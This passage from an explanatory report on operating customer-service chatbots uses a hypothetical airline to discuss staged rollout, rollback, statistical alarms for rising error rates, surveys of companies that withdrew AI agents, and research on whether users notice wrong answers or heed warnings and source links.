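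The operator then runs the repaired system on a fixed set of test cases, including the failed conversation and a few variations of it. If the operator also uses this set to choose among many versions, the winner's score will look too good, as Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge of their own test. Calder Air should set some cases aside and use them only for the final decision.

#### Gradual release and rollback

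Even a good test set leaves out some of what customers ask, so an operator should try a new version on a few customers first. T-Tech sent each candidate version 10% of eligible traffic for nine days, then sent the winner 45% for eight days, and kept reviewing conversations after the full launch.

Each customer should be randomly assigned to one version, so that nobody switches versions between messages. As further precautions, *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) had the same pool of staff handle escalations from both groups and checked that the groups had been similar before the experiment, for example in how often their chats were escalated.

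Some suppliers automate the whole process. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe a product from their company, FlowX.AI, that proposes repairs, tests them on a fixed set, releases the best one to about 10% of traffic and withdraws it if quality falls. In their example, the hallucination rate at an insurer drops from 28% to 8%, but the insurer and the numbers are invented, so the paper provides no evidence that the design works.

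Automatic withdrawal is also reliable only if staff review enough conversations. Suppose the old version of Calder Air's chatbot gives bad answers 5% of the time and the new one 10%. If staff read 300 answers from each, a standard statistical test will detect the difference only about two-thirds of the time. A few days without an alarm are therefore weak evidence that a new version is safe.

An operator can roll back only if it has kept the earlier prompt, documents, code and model settings together, because an old prompt may not work with a new document store. Rollback doesn't help if the developer has retired the old model or if the fault is a page that was already out of date. It also doesn't help customers who have received a wrong answer. With a complete log, Calder Air could find everyone who was told the wrong refund limit and write to them before they miss the deadline.

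### An alarm for rising error rates

An alarm for chatbot errors has to use judgements of the answers. Customers' questions are the easiest thing to monitor automatically, because software can compare this week's mix of subjects with last month's and raise an alarm if it changes. But a strike that triples the number of refund questions would set off this alarm even if every answer were right. The alarm would also miss a change to the refund limit, which might make every answer about the limit wrong.

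Repeating an ordinary statistical test doesn't work well for this, because false alarms add up and staff would soon learn to ignore them. If Calder Air ran a weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, and the weeks were independent, it would have a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm in a year.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, propose an alarm that operators can check as often as they like. At each step, people label a few randomly chosen answers and a model grades many more. The system combines the two into a prediction-powered estimate of the error rate. It sets the weight on the model's grades according to how well they matched human labels in earlier steps. It doesn't use the current labels for this, because choosing the weight after seeing them could bias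 the estimate.

The system averages these estimates from launch onwards and subtracts a margin of error to get a lower limit, L_t. The margin is wide enough to cover every step at once, which is why frequent checking does no harm. From labelled answers collected before launch, the system also calculates an upper limit on the normal error rate, U₀. It raises the alarm when

L_t > U₀ + ε,

where ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate.

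Suppose Calder Air's staff found 10 bad answers among 500 before launch, a rate of 2%. The airline can then be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3.4%. If it tolerates an increase of one percentage point, the alarm goes off once the lower limit on the average live error rate passes 4.4%.

#### What the guarantee covers

If the true average never rises above the normal rate plus ε, the chance of the alarm ever going off is at most δ_S + δ_T, where δ_S is the chance that U₀ is too low and δ_T is the chance that L_t is ever too high. The airline picks both numbers. This guarantee holds regardless of how good the grading model is or how traffic changes, although a poor grader delays the alarm. The human labels do have to be correct and come from a random sample at each step. If staff don't know that the refund limit has changed, the alarm won't go off.

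The guarantee limits false alarms but not how long it takes to detect a real problem. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answered benchmark questions, with one human label and 15 automatic ones per step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The alarm went off around step 500, compared with 530 for a version that used only the human labels. Better graders shortened the delay, and with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the alarm went off at about step 450 on average.

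If Calder Air labelled 20 answers a day and its data behaved like the data in this experiment, the alarm would go off about 15 days after the trouble began. At 500,000 answers a month, the chatbot would give about 250,000 answers in that time. The experiments also generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is more than many operators would accept. A stricter setting would take longer to detect the trouble.

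Averaging from launch causes a further delay. Suppose 2% of the chatbot's answers are wrong for the first 100 days, and then an outdated page raises the rate to 10%. Even with perfect measurements, the average would take another 43 days to pass 4.4%. If the airline started a new average every 30 days, the longest wait would be much shorter because fewer good days would dilute the bad ones. But each new average adds another chance of a false alarm. To keep the total chance for a year at 5%, the airline would have to allow only about 0.4% for each of 12 averages, which would also delay the alarm.

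The method is therefore best at detecting unexpected, lasting deterioration, such as a model update that makes the chatbot slightly worse on many subjects. A separate average for refunds would show a sudden failure on that subject sooner than an average for all questions, if staff label enough refund answers. When Calder Air changes a rule, rerunning its test questions on that subject is quicker than waiting for an alarm.

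## Surveys of companies and studies of customers

Few operators publish audits of their chatbots, so surveys of managers and engineers are the main source of information about those that don't. Surveys show how companies look for failures and what makes them withdraw a system, but can't measure how often chatbots are wrong. Experiments with users show what happens when a wrong answer reaches them.

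### Companies that withdrew a chatbot

In 2026 Sinch, which sells a communications platform to businesses, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports that 62% of their organisations had AI agents dealing with customers, and that 74% of those had withdrawn one. The question, which appears in Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), was whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". These were the answers:

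| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes, because of a leak of personal or other data | 30.7% |
| Yes, because of hallucination or brand risk | 20.8% |
| Yes, because of a lack of auditability | 16.8% |
| Yes, for another governance reason | 5.9% |
| No | 22.8% |
| Don't know | 3.0% |

Only about a fifth of the companies gave hallucination as the reason, and that answer also covers "brand risk", which could mean a rude reply. A "yes" can be a sign of good practice. If Calder Air released a new version to 10% of customers, saw more errors and went back to the old one, it would have to answer yes.

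The 74% therefore can't be turned into a failure rate. A bank that switched its chatbot off for an afternoon after one leak in a million conversations would answer yes, while a shop whose chatbot gets 5% of its answers wrong would answer no if nobody had noticed. The result also depends on who answers, since 77% of technical leaders reported a rollback, compared with 69% of business leaders.

Sinch blames most of the trouble on communications infrastructure, which it sells. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between companies' satisfaction with their infrastructure and their confidence in deploying AI. But 75% of the companies that called themselves confident had withdrawn an agent, almost exactly the overall rate. The correlation therefore doesn't show that better infrastructure prevents failures.

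### Why companies with mature guardrails report more rollbacks

Among companies that described their guardrails as fully mature, 81% had withdrawn an agent. Sinch thinks these companies simply detect more failures. Its chief product officer, Daniel Morris, says in the news report *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* that they are "seeing failures sooner". This is plausible, but the survey covered failures that companies knew of, so it doesn't measure how many the others missed.

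More ambitious use could produce the same gap. Suppose every agent has an independent 36% chance of being withdrawn at some point. A company with three agents then has a 74% chance of at least one rollback, and a company with four has an 83% chance, even if both monitor their agents equally well. The survey provides some support for this explanation, because financial companies with more mature guardrails were also further along in deployment. But financial companies overall had a rollback rate of 69%, which was below the average.

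A company may also have built its guardrails because an earlier chatbot leaked customer data, and the word "ever" means the survey counts that failure even though it came before the guardrails. To separate these explanations, a survey would have to ask when each rollback happened and how many agents and conversations the company had at the time. Without that information, the 81% isn't evidence that guardrails cause or prevent failures.

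### How engineers check their systems

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 people who build AI agents, 86 of whom worked on systems in production or in a pilot. The researchers, who had no platform to sell, also interviewed 20 teams. Many of the systems are not customer chatbots, since 52% mainly serve employees and 40% mainly serve outside customers.

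People check the output of 74% of the systems, an LLM judge checks 52%, and fixed rules check 42%. Only 31 respondents answered this question, so 74% represents 23 systems, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 88%. Respondents could choose several methods, so their answers don't support the abstract's statement that 74% "depend primarily" on human evaluation.

Every interviewed team that used a judge also used human reviewers. On some of these teams, the judge scores its confidence in each answer. Experts then read the low-confidence answers, plus a random sample of the rest to see what the judge misses.

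Fifteen of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test cases with expected answers. Some teams said that building a test set took months, or that their clients' systems were too different to share one. The 15 teams relied instead on comparisons between versions, users' feedback and monitoring after launch. This is risky for a company chatbot, because customers often can't tell that an answer is wrong. Feedback can also come very late. One insurance team learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

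Human review is easier for these systems than for a live chat because two-thirds of them can take minutes or longer to respond, which gives an employee time to approve the result. Only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed an immediate reply. Teams with customer-facing systems more often restricted what the system could do, using fixed sequences of steps, searches limited to particular documents, and human approval at critical points.

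Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through their own networks and at industry events, and they warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The respondents can still reliably describe what they do and what they find difficult. For example, 38% ranked technical performance, including reliability, as their top priority, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. But an engineer's report that staff review the answers doesn't show how many errors the staff catch.

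### Whether customers notice wrong answers

Suppose Calder Air's chatbot tells a customer that she has 30 days to claim a refund, when the limit is 14. She might doubt the answer, look up the fare conditions, or rely on what she was told and claim too late, on day 20. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin call these responses skepticism, verification and reliance in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which reviews 18 studies. All 18 examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. Most used quizzes, searches or medical cases, and Blanchard and colleagues found very little research on real organisations' chatbots.

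People seem to check AI answers less often than they say they do. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI, most of whom said they verify answers at least some of the time. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tracked 308 people answering difficult questions with a chatbot's help, and 189 of them (61%) never clicked on a source. These participants had less at stake than a customer claiming a refund, so customers may check more often.

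In records of real conversations, too, most replies don't question the answer. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's next message, all from general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Of the replies to a claim or recommendation that could be checked, 28.7% asked for support or disputed it. Nobody assessed whether the answers were right, so this figure can't show what share of wrong answers users caught. The data also leave out people who read an answer and left, as a customer with a quick question about refunds probably would, and any checks users made elsewhere.

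Doubt doesn't always protect people either. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Blanchard and colleagues planted plausible false statements in a chatbot's answers and recorded how people used those answers in quizzes, summaries and travel plans. They report that the participants who relied most on the chatbot copied whole paragraphs and sometimes accepted a false statement after hesitating over it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes another experiment, in which people who trusted the chatbot more did worse when it was wrong, while those who knew more about chatbots did better.

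Customers can also make mistakes when using a capable model. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised study in which 1,298 members of the public used older models to assess ten medical scenarios. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources. An operator that tests only its chatbot's answers would miss this kind of failure.

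### Warning labels

A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is the cheapest way to get customers to check its answers. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that such general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed.

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, the students read an argument for the other, supposedly from ChatGPT. They changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without a warning and 15.9% with one. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59, so the experiment can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The students also rarely followed the advice even without a warning, so there was little room for a warning to lower that rate.

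*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people on the influence of a one-sided ChatGPT article about economics. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer, tested in the first experiment, changed neither readers' trust in AI nor the article's influence on them. A longer passage explaining why AI makes mistakes lowered readers' general trust in AI but left the article's influence about the same.

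The best result for a disclaimer comes from Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They had 400 people answer questions alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had arranged to be good or bad. On logic questions from a law school admission test, a reminder to verify the advice had this effect:

| | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
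|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |

A higher ratio means people were better at telling good advice from bad. But the reminder made no significant difference to the ratio when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. The improvement on the logic questions was the only significant one among 12 comparisons of this ratio, so it could be due to chance. Even with the reminder, people followed 44% of the bad advice, and their final answers were not significantly more accurate.

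Warnings can matter more in court. The Hangzhou court counted the notices in the developer's favour, and disclaimers helped OpenAI in Georgia. A notice may therefore protect a defendant even if it doesn't help users spot errors. Blanchard and colleagues cite Air Canada's defeat as evidence that this protection is limited, but none of the airline's reported arguments relied on a warning beside the chatbot. The German ruling on Google's summaries is better evidence, because the judges considered whether users knew that AI makes mistakes.

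More specific warnings look more promising. In one of the reviewed studies, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people spot its errors in three kinds of task. Calder Air could put a note beside every refund answer, asking the customer to check the deadline against the one on the booking page. None of the 18 studies compared risky topics with safer ones, so they don't show whether customers would heed the note more on refunds than on lounge hours.

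Corrections also work better than general warnings. In the second experiment by Spearing and colleagues, a rebuttal of the article's claims reduced the article's influence, and the rebuttal combined with the earlier passage about AI removed that influence. This supports sending the correct refund limit to customers who received a wrong one.

### Source links and stated confidence

Kim and colleagues varied whether a chatbot's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the chatbot.

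| What came with the answer | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, but people still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, which raises these figures. Company chatbots usually explain their answers, so the fairest comparison is between the second and fourth rows, where adding sources cut agreement with wrong answers by only six points.

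When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked on a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't click. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. These links were also real and mostly relevant, whereas Onweller and colleagues showed that a chatbot's own citations often fail to support its claims. Some answers have no link to check. In the conversations studied by Biswas and Lin, 31.9% of the answers that people replied to mentioned research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address.

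Less evidence supports telling customers how confident the chatbot is. Warren and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, showed 5,151 people answers with different labels for confidence or sources. The labels slightly changed people's opinions of the answers, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. In earlier interviews with eight users, some thought "85% confidence" meant an 85% chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was right or came from the source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer.

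In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting uncertain words made people reject more bad advice on the logic questions. They also seemed to follow less of the good advice, 52% compared with 66%, though that drop could be chance. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants who received uncertainty estimates still didn't check the answers, and others complained that they couldn't tell where the numbers came from. Calder Air would do better to use a confidence score internally, to decide when to hand off, than to show it to customers.

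### An easy route to a person

None of the 18 studies reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues tested whether easy access to a human agent protects people from wrong answers. The experiments at T-Tech and Alibaba included handoffs but didn't vary how easily customers could ask for them.

A button marked "Talk to an agent" probably has the same weakness as a warning, because a customer who believes the wrong refund limit has no reason to press it. It should help more when the chatbot says it doesn't know, or when the customer already suspects a mistake. The system can start a handoff even when the customer has no doubts, but only if it recognises that an answer is risky.

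Calder Air could test the button by showing it to a random half of customers beside their refund answers. Staff would then review a random sample of conversations from each half, pick out the wrong answers, and count how many of the customers who received them got the right information before their deadline. Counting the people who press the button would not be enough to judge it, since most of them may already have had a correct answer.
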